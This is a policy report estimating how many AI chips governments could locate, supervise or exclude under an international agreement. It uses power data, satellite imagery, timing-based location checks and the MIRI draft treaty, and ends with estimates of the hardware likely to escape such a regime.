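A large cluster's electricity use is very hard to hide. CoreWeave's disclosures imply about 1.47 kilowatts of equipment power per H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that cooling and other building loads add around 30 percent, and that one gigawatt is enough for about a million American homes, or one kilowatt per home.

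| H100s in one place | Equipment power | With cooling | Roughly comparable load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 147 MW | 190 MW | A city with 190,000 homes |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 19 MW | A town with 19,000 homes |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1.9 MW | A large office building or hospital |
| 16 | 24 kW | 31 kW | A few homes at their busiest |

No power company could overlook the load in the first row, but a cluster of 1,000 H100s would not stand out among a city's factories and hospitals. The draft treaty would require monitoring only above 16 H100s, and that many could run in a house, since a 200-amp connection at 240 volts, common in American homes, can deliver up to 48 kilowatts. The electricity bill would be about 30 times the average household's, but a busy restaurant's might be similar.

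Large clusters are also hard to finance in secret. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of equipment power. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would cost $5.6 billion, which few organizations could spend without lenders or shareholders knowing. A thousand would cost about $56 million, which many private companies could afford.

Better chips make a given amount of computing easier to hide because they use less power. With Nvidia's GB200 systems, 100,000 H100e need about 83 megawatts instead of 147. If a sanctioned project took all new production, everyone else would stop getting these improvements.

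### Sales records and company disclosures

Chip designers and server makers together know the first buyer of almost every data-center chip, however small the order. A search would naturally start with their records, but these contain little information about later owners. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who says the US export-control agency has no reliable way to know where chips go after the initial export. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Sales records alone might have led investigators only as far as that company.

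Smugglers commonly use a shell company in a third country that imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and then disappears, according to Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The manufacturer may not know, or may not acknowledge, that its chips were diverted. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. In December 2026 he conceded to Congress that some chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

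Customs records cover chips that cross a border, if they are declared honestly, but not chips that move within a country. Governments can also track individual shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. This can expose a smuggling route, but it can't locate chips that arrived years ago.

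Asking the owners would cover far more hardware. Seven American companies owned about 78 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the US government could order each of them to list its sites and the chips at each one. A company that size would risk being exposed if it gave a false list, because thousands of employees, landlords, suppliers and auditors know about parts of its hardware, and any of them might reveal it. Small private owners would run less of this risk because fewer people know about their hardware.

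### Permits and satellite images

Epoch AI's public map of AI data centers shows how much a search without legal powers can find. In September 2026 the map covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites. By November 6 the estimate was 45 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. The interval is wide, presumably because each site's capacity and the world total are both estimates.

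A newer count by Epoch AI covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of equipment power. The five largest have about 4.9 million H100e, or 1,100 per megawatt. At the same ratio, all 99 sites would have 17 million H100e, about 43 percent of the roughly 40 million sold by September. That share agrees well with the published coverage, but Epoch AI produced nearly all of the inputs, so this isn't an independent check.

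Epoch AI usually learns of a site from the news, a company announcement or another database, and then looks for it in satellite images. For example, press reports placed some Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, without giving an address. The researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

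Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. As at Huawei's Horinger campus, the cooling units also indicate how much power the computers use:

equipment power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans. Its method also includes an overhead for heat from lighting and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model puts their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts of cooling by the usual industry conversion.

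Few comparisons are that close. When Epoch AI had another estimate of a site's power, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of it. But the researchers had tuned the model on the same reference data, so its errors on new sites are probably larger. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the power figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of that size.

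Permits are often more precise. Backup generators burn diesel, so American data centers normally need an air-quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of new loads can help too. But plans change after a permit is issued, the largest sites increasingly have less backup power than they need at their peak, and many governments outside the United States publish much less.

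The map has gaps partly because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, especially in the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Many of the older chips that would matter to a search are therefore in buildings it did not try to map. Epoch AI also says that many data centers below 100 megawatts are missing and could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Some large buildings are hard to assess even once found. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

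Because of these choices, 44 percent is a low estimate of what a determined search could find. Even private researchers could find more. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies its own data-center model based on satellite imagery, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The unmapped 55 percent would be about 22 million H100e. At 1,100 H100e per megawatt, they would fill 400 sites of 50 megawatts or 2,000 sites of 10 megawatts. An intelligence agency could plausibly examine that many sites, though 10-megawatt sites would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary industrial buildings.

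New chips are probably becoming easier to find, because developers keep building bigger sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 690,000 in March 2026.

Satellite images are much more useful for finding a site than for estimating how much computing it holds. If an estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, a site that appears to hold 100,000 H100e could hold 140,000. The extra 40,000 would be a substantial cluster, and hiding it inside a known data center might be easier than building a secret data center. The images also don't show who is using the chips, and the rental arrangement for a particular site is often secret.

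### What a government could add

A government could require electricity companies to identify their large customers. A list of everyone drawing more than one megawatt would include any cluster of more than about 500 H100s with its own grid connection. It would also include many factories, hospitals and office buildings. Bitcoin mines would be particularly hard to distinguish from AI clusters, because they also run computers and fans day and night. The list would miss clusters that have their own generators or share a building with another heavy user.

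Inspectors could then visit the suspicious addresses. An inspection works for a cluster of any size and can establish the number of chips, their serial numbers and their owner. For a site that has declared its chips, inspectors need to check only a small random sample:

chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Here *f* is the fraction of declared chips that are missing and *n* is the number the inspectors ask to see. If an owner had secretly moved 5 percent of the chips elsewhere, asking to see 59 chips chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. A sample of that size works as well at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 5,000. But it only detects chips missing from a declared site, and the inspectors would still have to find them.

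There are few inspectors. *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a Bloomberg report on staff shortages at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. A global search would need far more inspectors, as well as permission to enter buildings in dozens of countries.

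IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that governments could introduce in about a year, and divides them into checks on where a chip is, who has it and what they use it for. Who has a chip and what they use it for would matter at least as much to a sanctioned project as where it is, and location alone doesn't settle either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's regional customers or be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

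### Timing a chip's replies

The most widely discussed way to check a chip's location remotely is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a signal. The chip replies and proves its identity with a secret key built into the hardware. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

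Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 150 kilometers between a chip and a server. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometers. The Chinese mainland is farther away than that, so the chip cannot be there. Signals in fiber-optic cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the actual limit is closer to 1,000 kilometers, but a cautious inspector would use the larger figure.

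A quick reply proves that a chip is close, but a slow one may mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. A chip that is broken or has no internet connection doesn't reply at all. The method therefore works best for owners who want to show that they are following the rules. For other owners, it produces a list of chips that didn't reply, which somebody has to investigate.

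IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers timing signals between a chip and "landmark" servers at known locations the most promising method, and concludes that a software-only version would be feasible and fairly cheap. Satellite navigation is more precise, but IAPS considers it easier to falsify, and its signals are too weak to reach inside a data center. Transformer reports estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 new landmark servers. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, which is tiny compared with the price of the chips. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so the cost could be even lower.

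Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen are more guarded in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. They judge that a timing system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible option and would scale better than inspections alone. But they call the cost "non-trivial" and believe the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention. They recommend that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and that an independent organization run the servers.

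The recommended central register is important for finding undeclared sites because it would show which chips had failed to respond and let investigators go back to their last known owners. Without it, nobody would know those chips were missing. IAPS also recommends combining the timing method with a register. For chips that have already changed hands, somebody would first have to reconstruct the ownership history from sales records.

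Export controls also need less precision than a search inside one country. Knowing that a chip is within 1,500 kilometers of a landmark can show that it is in Malaysia rather than China, but not which Texas data center it is in. A landmark inside or next to the data center could help. A reply within 0.1 milliseconds would place the chip within 15 kilometers of the landmark, if the chip could answer that quickly.

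### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software that can help locate chips. It announced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install it on their servers, where it sends Nvidia data on the chips' condition and uses communication delays to assess their location, as EconoTimes reports in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

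On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show US auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, and that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. 100,000 is about 1.4 percent of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and a smaller share of the total once later shipments are included. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

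Much of the existing stock could support such checks. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The demonstration on the H100, a Hopper chip, suggests that this limit comes from the software rather than the hardware. Hoppers and Blackwells make up most of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, so in principle the method could extend to well over half of the world's stock.

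The list of supported chips does not include the A100 or gaming cards. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascends would need their own systems. This is a minor problem for TPUs and Trainium, because Google and Amazon hold nearly all of them. The owner of any older chip has to install the software, which someone hiding a cluster would not do.

No US law requires location checks yet. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export and make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) says companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or timed replies. It adds that the system could locate a diverted chip but not disable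 it.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. Given the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own product, feasibility now seems a weaker objection than the possible loss of foreign customers, who may not trust chips that report to an American server.

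In early December 2026 Congress was still considering the bill, possibly as part of the annual defense act. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing as high as 65 percent. The bill would apply to chips before export, so it would do little about chips already abroad and nothing about those that stay in the United States, which has received 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022.

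### How much would be left to find

The ownership estimates for the end of 2025 give a rough idea of how far each method could go.

| Holder | Share of world stock | Most useful way to locate the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Seven large American companies | 78% | Orders to declare sites, checked against satellite images |
| The next 15 neoclouds, and Tesla | up to 5% | Orders from their home governments, Nvidia's software |
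| Chinese companies, official purchases | 5% | Declarations if China takes part, satellite images if not |
| Other owners, mostly unlisted | 9% | Sales records, then electricity data and inspections |
| Buyers of smuggled chips | 3% | Chinese police, or intelligence work |

The first two rows add up to about 83 percent of the whole stock, and China's participation would raise this to 88 percent. These figures equal the shares of the outside stock only if the project starts with no chips of its own.

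If the project took over the hyperscalers, the outside stock would lose the chips that are easiest to locate and shrink to 29 percent of the world total. About 12 of those 29 points, or 41 percent of the outside stock, could be readily located. Adding China's chips would raise that share to 59 percent. The hardware in the last two rows would be the same in either case, about 12 percent of the world's stock. If the shares were unchanged in September 2026, that would be 4.8 million H100e, nearly three times as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

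Most of the unlocated chips could still be found. The unlisted owners are mainly legitimate businesses and institutions, which have little reason to hide their chips until a project threatens them. A government that collected sales records and built its register early might find nine-tenths of these owners' chips. If China also joined and its police found half of the smuggled chips, only about 2.5 percent of the world's stock would remain unlocated. Both fractions are guesses, but they aren't absurd for a search with broad international support.

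The last 2.5 percent, about 1 million H100e, would be very hard to locate. It would be enough for 1,000 clusters that each use no more power than a large building. Such clusters would not stand out in satellite images, and in electricity records they would appear among many ordinary customers. Their owners would also be the ones who had ignored the register or deliberately evaded it, so the success rate among the first 97.5 percent would be a poor guide to finding them. Searchers would, however, have time and informants. Scattered clusters are also much less useful for a frontier training run, and bringing the chips together would make them easier to find.

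Governments would also struggle to know when they had found all the hardware. Epoch AI's sales estimates are far too uncertain to reveal a shortfall of 2.5 percent. Manufacturers' serial numbers could provide an exact total, but owners may throw away broken chips without telling anyone. If owners had scrapped 1 percent of 40 million H100e without keeping records, the list of missing hardware would include 400,000 H100e that no longer existed, and investigators could not easily distinguish the scrapped hardware from hidden hardware.

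## How much of the outside stock could be excluded

To exclude a chip from frontier work, somebody has to remove it, disable it or supervise its use, because knowing where it is does not stop its owner from training a model on it. If the United States and China both took part, about 1.2 million of the roughly 40 million H100e sold by September 2026 would probably escape every such measure, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 3.2 million. If China stayed out, the figure would be closer to 3.7 million, and much of that capacity would run openly in large data centers. These are our own estimates, and they depend on guesses about how well governments would enforce the rules.

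### Six ways to exclude a chip

The options differ a lot in price and speed. The costs below are rough calculations from 2025 prices.

| Option | Legal basis in the United States | Approximate cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise chips in place | A law carrying out a treaty | $6 to $260 per H100e a year | Days at the largest sites |
| Move chips to monitored sites | The same law | Transport and new data-center space | Months |
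| Buy or seize chips | A sale, or eminent domain with compensation | $15,000 to $26,000 per H100e | Months or longer |
| Disable chips remotely | A law requiring the mechanism | $8,000 to $14,000 per H100e a year in lost rent | One to five years to develop |
| Stop new sales | Export controls, and a new law for domestic sales | Suppliers' lost revenue | Immediate, for new chips only |
| Wait for old chips to wear out | None needed | Very little | Three to six years, probably more |

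Supervision is cheap because owners keep earning money from their chips. Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for on-site supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. If the chips that Epoch AI has not mapped are in sites of 10 to 50 megawatts, between 500 and 2,100 sites hold most of the world's stock. Putting two inspectors at each would take 1,000 to 4,200 people and, at an assumed $250,000 per person per year, cost between $250 million and about $1 billion a year. Round-the-clock teams from several countries might need ten times as many people, which gives the upper figure of $260 per H100e.

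A government can end supervision by expelling the inspectors. Under the assumptions in the MIRI draft agreement described below (8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed), a site with 100,000 H100e would then pass the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about ten weeks, so other governments would have that long to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and say a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments instead destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories. They still prefer supervision because it preserves the benefits of existing AI.

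Moving chips makes sense mainly for small clusters, which are too numerous to supervise one by one. The owners could keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. But spare data-center capacity is scarce, and moving 1 million H100e would require 1.1 to 1.9 gigawatts of it, depending on the chips' age.

Buying the chips is simpler, and it may be the only option a reluctant owner would welcome. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 in 2025 at around $26,000. Nvidia received $33,000 to $42,000 per GB200 chip, or about $15,000 per H100e. If a project had already taken over the hyperscalers, buying everything else, about 11.6 million H100e, would cost $170 billion to $300 billion, or between a sixth and a third of what the world is spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. Buying only the 3.6 million H100e that belong to unlisted owners would cost $54 billion to $92 billion.

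Remote disabling would be the fastest method if chips already supported it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years, but only if somebody were already tracking them. Remote disabling would therefore do little to exclude hidden chips. It would be more useful as a backup to supervision, because a host government that expelled the inspectors would lose the use of its chips.

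### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed public plan for excluding hardware is the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as an example of what governments could sign. The draft gives exact numbers, but Scher and colleagues describe many of them as best guesses that need further study.

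The draft applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work together on the same task. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers would be exempt, but a third in the same building would bring all three under the rules. Ten H200s would also be covered, because each has more memory than an H100.

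Consumer cards have no blanket exemption. The draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware designed for other purposes, so 38 RTX 5090s in one place would exceed the computing limit, and 161 RTX 3070s would exceed the memory limit. A gamer with one or two cards would have no duties. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to notice people assembling new clusters from loose chips, but only by monitoring sales of more than one H100e. An RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 H100e, so somebody could buy 38 of them one at a time without triggering that check.

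Training would fall under four rules.

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A run above 10²² FLOP needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who see the code and data. It may use only techniques from an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

The first limit is below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose weights are public, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. The agreement's technical body could also approve larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

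The cluster limit and the training limits fit together fairly well. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same speed, though, the chips would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in 73 days. The owner of a small, lawful and unmonitored cluster could therefore break that limit, and inspectors would have no routine way of noticing.

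Each government would have 120 days to register its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are, and owners would keep legal title to their chips. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, and governments might pay a reduced price for them. That rule would help with the problem of owners throwing chips away without telling anyone.

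The 120-day deadline looks too optimistic even by the timeline in the draft's appendix. Under that timeline, governments would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. But it allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100e, which Scher and colleagues think may be quite difficult to find.

Inspectors would then have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. The draft lists cameras, power measurements, declarations of what the chips are computing, and repeat runs to check those declarations. One of its simplest ideas is to replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones. Running a model requires much less communication between chips than training one, so slow cables would let models run but prevent most training, without inspectors needing to see any customer's data. Training methods such as DiLoCo weaken this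 safeguard because they exchange data far less often. The draft would ban research into distributed training methods that could enable superintelligence development outside monitored facilities, but researchers have already published several methods for training over slow connections.

New chips would continue to go to monitored facilities, and the United States and China could jointly cap annual production so that no country could stockpile. The chip industry could therefore keep growing under the draft, unlike under a plan that ended sales.

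The agreement's first stage does not include a sanctioned project, though Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions later. Adding a project at the start would probably make the rules harder to enforce, because the owners of the outside stock would be accepting limits that did not apply to one competitor.

### Cost, property, privacy and countries that refuse

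The direct cost of supervision is small, but the draft has an expensive fallback. If the agreement's technical body could not be sure what certain chips were doing, their owner would have to power them off and let inspectors check that they stayed off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls this a last resort because it gives up the economic benefits of running AI models. At 2025 rental rates, and with 80 percent of capacity rented, 40 million H100e would bring in $330 billion to $560 billion a year. Shutting them all down permanently would forgo revenue on that scale, and users would presumably lose benefits worth more than they pay. Monitoring technology reliable enough to avoid a shutdown would therefore be worth a great deal of money. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, adds that rivals need to trust the monitoring, so even a widespread suspicion that someone could cheat might force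 a shutdown.

Owners could object that the state was taking their property. The main reply in the draft is that they would keep title, income and remote access. If the US government did take chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that it could rely on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets it seize private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. American courts would probably have to decide whether an order to move chips or power them off also requires payment. If it did, the cost of moving small clusters could approach the cost of buying them. In other countries the answer would depend on local law.

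The privacy objection is strongest for training runs above 10²² FLOP. Chinese inspectors would see all the code and data an American company planned to use, and vice versa. The draft requires that access be supervised and logged, and forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away, but inspectors could still remember good ideas they saw. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information, and count this among the agreement's drawbacks.

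Military and intelligence sites are a harder case. The draft would let sensitive facilities use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let such sites be tracked at all, and that an honest state would still have to convince its rivals that it was hiding nothing. If governments kept even 1 percent of the world's stock in closed facilities, they would have 400,000 H100e, enough for two training runs the size of Grok 4's in 90 days.

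Countries that refused to sign would face a near-total ban on buying AI chips and the equipment to make them. Members could also stop these countries from renting computing power abroad. If a country still worked toward superintelligence, the draft provides for diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might contain a small number of holdouts, but not if they had enough untracked hardware.

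Countries that refuse to join could acquire chips before the rules took effect. Barnett expects that governments anticipating a ban might stockpile them, and announced projects show how many one country could obtain legally. If HUMAIN installed the 1.5 million H100e it has announced in Saudi Arabia and the country then refused to join, HUMAIN alone would have more unsupervised computing power than all the hidden clusters in our central estimate for a regime that includes China.

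Taiwan needs a special arrangement because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there, but most countries do not recognize Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a more general objection from Mueller, that AI compute is "just distributed computing". In his view, governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. The draft partly avoids this problem by ignoring small holdings. But somebody could then divide a job among several cloud providers to keep each part below the reporting limit, much as money launderers divide deposits. The draft makes this illegal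 by treating chips that work on the same task as one cluster, but that rule would be hard to enforce because each provider sees only its own part of the job.

### What happens after sales stop

The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. A halt in sales would therefore leave outsiders with mostly new chips. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. If every chip lasted exactly *L* years and the stock had been growing by a factor of *g* each year, the share of all chips ever sold that still worked *t* years after a halt would be

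share working = 1 − *g*^−(*L* − *t*)

until *t* reached *L*, when the last chips would fail. The table uses growth of 2.6-fold a year, the rate in the latest data.

| Years after the halt | 3-year life | 4.5-year life | 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 99% | more than 99% |
| 1 | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 62% | 91% | 98% |
| 3 | 0% | 76% | 94% |
| 4 | 0% | 38% | 85% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 62% |

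Real chips would fail at different ages, so the decline would start earlier and end much later. Owners would probably also keep chips in use longer, because they could no longer replace working ones with better ones. To make them last, owners could run chips less hard and repair broken servers with parts from other servers.

Meanwhile, better algorithms would make the surviving chips more useful. If the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, each surviving chip would be nine times as effective two years after a halt. Even with a three-year chip life, 62 percent of the chips would remain, and the stock could do 5.5 times as much useful training as at the start. With a six-year life, it could do 25 times as much after three years. Waiting alone is therefore a poor way to exclude chips, at least unless governments also slowed research.

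A halt to new sales would be most useful for preventing growth. If sales continued on the recent trend, the world total would pass 100 million H100e by September 2027. A government that expects to restrict the outside stock eventually would save more work by stopping or registering new sales early than by searching for chips later. Barnett similarly argues that tracking new production looks considerably easier than finding chips already sold, and that wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

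### Estimating the remainder

No one appears to have published an estimate of how much hardware would escape a serious attempt to exclude it, so the table below gives our own. We assume that the United States and China take part, nearly all other countries follow, and governments have two years to enforce the rules. We apply the ownership shares from the end of 2025 to a stock of 40 million H100e, ignore chips that have worn out, and count a chip as excluded if inspectors reliably supervise it.

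| Holder | Stock (million H100e) | Share that escapes: low, central, high | Remainder (thousand H100e): low, central, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven large American companies | 31.2 | 0%, 0.2%, 1% | 0, 60, 310 |
| Next 15 neoclouds, and Tesla | 2.0 | 0.5%, 2%, 10% | 10, 40, 200 |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 2.0 | 1%, 5%, 25% | 20, 100, 500 |
| Other owners, mostly unlisted | 3.6 | 2%, 10%, 30% | 70, 360, 1,080 |
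| Buyers of smuggled chips | 1.2 | 20%, 50%, 90% | 240, 600, 1,080 |
| **Total** | **40.0** | **0.9%, 2.9%, 7.9%** | **340, 1,160, 3,170** |

The large companies have the lowest rates because governments know where their sites are and can check the companies' lists against sales records. The small central share allows for theft, false reports of scrapped chips, and forbidden work that supervisors miss. Smaller cloud companies could get away with a false list more easily, and they operate in more countries.

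For Chinese companies, the central figure allows for some chips being in closed state facilities, and the high figure allows for the government signing the agreement but secretly keeping a quarter of the hardware. American military sites could reasonably get a similar allowance, but this report includes them under "other owners" because there is no public count of their chips.

The 10 percent rate for unlisted owners is based on the assumption that sales records and a register would reach nine-tenths of their chips. The rates for smuggled chips are the least certain in the table. The buyers of these chips have already evaded one set of rules, though Chinese police might trace some of them through the sellers. The size of the smuggled stock is also uncertain, because the table assumes that smuggling kept pace with legal sales in 2026. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and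 1 million H100s were smuggled into China.

The smuggling record is also the best available check on the total. Epoch AI estimates that about 3 percent of the world's stock had been smuggled past American export controls by the end of 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 8 percent. Our range for the remainder is nearly the same, but this is partly a coincidence. Enforcement was weak, which suggests the loss under a full agreement would be smaller, but American owners had no reason to hide their chips, which suggests it would be larger.

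Adding up the high column assumes that everything goes wrong at once. This is less pessimistic than it may seem, because the problems would tend to occur together. A poorly funded inspectorate or a half-hearted Chinese government would raise the figures in most rows.

China's participation affects the total more than any other assumption. If China stayed out, all 2 million H100e of official purchases and all 1.2 million of smuggled chips would escape, and the central estimate of the remainder would rise from 1.2 to 3.7 million H100e, or 9 percent of the world's stock. The remainder would then keep growing, because Huawei alone is likely to add almost 0.9 million H100e in 2026.

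The kind of project makes little difference to how much computing would escape exclusion. If the project took over the hyperscalers, the outside stock would shrink from 40 million to 11.6 million H100e, but the central estimate of the amount that escaped would fall only from about 1.16 million to 1.1 million. The share of the outside stock that escaped would therefore rise from 3 to nearly 10 percent.

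The table omits consumer cards. Their nominal 16 million H100e would stay outside almost any regime, because millions of people own them in amounts far below the draft's cluster limit. Only consumer cards gathered into undeclared clusters belong in the remainder. RTX 5090s, the cards best suited to such clusters, may total as much as 1 million H100e. If 5 percent of them ended up in undeclared clusters, they would add up to 50,000 H100e to the total.

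### What the remainder could train

A cluster's training capacity follows from

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a training run achieves. The table assumes 40 percent utilization for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and the H100's peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Training at 8 bits could double the results. Training Grok 4, one of the largest runs with a public estimate by the end of 2025, took roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

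| H100s in one cluster | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with the draft's 10²⁴ limit | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 300 times | 1/2 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 30 times | 1/20 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times | 1/200 |
| 100 | 3 × 10²³ | 1/3 | 1/2,000 |
| 16 | 5 × 10²² | 1/20 | 1/12,000 |

A cluster needs about 325 H100s to reach the draft's limit in 90 days. In the same time, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could nearly match the compute used to train DeepSeek v3, which was near the frontier in late 2024 and is well behind it now. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026, a thousand times what the hidden cluster could do.

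The whole central remainder would have a nominal capacity of 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about six times Grok 4's training. That total means little if many separate owners hold the chips. If the remainder consists of 1,200 clusters with about 1,000 H100e each, their owners could train 1,200 separate models at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but those models together would not equal one model trained with a thousand times as much computation. If it consists of 75,000 clusters of 16 H100e, none could exceed 5 × 10²² FLOP in the same time. A dozen clusters with 100,000 H100e each would be far more dangerous, but they would also be the easiest to find.

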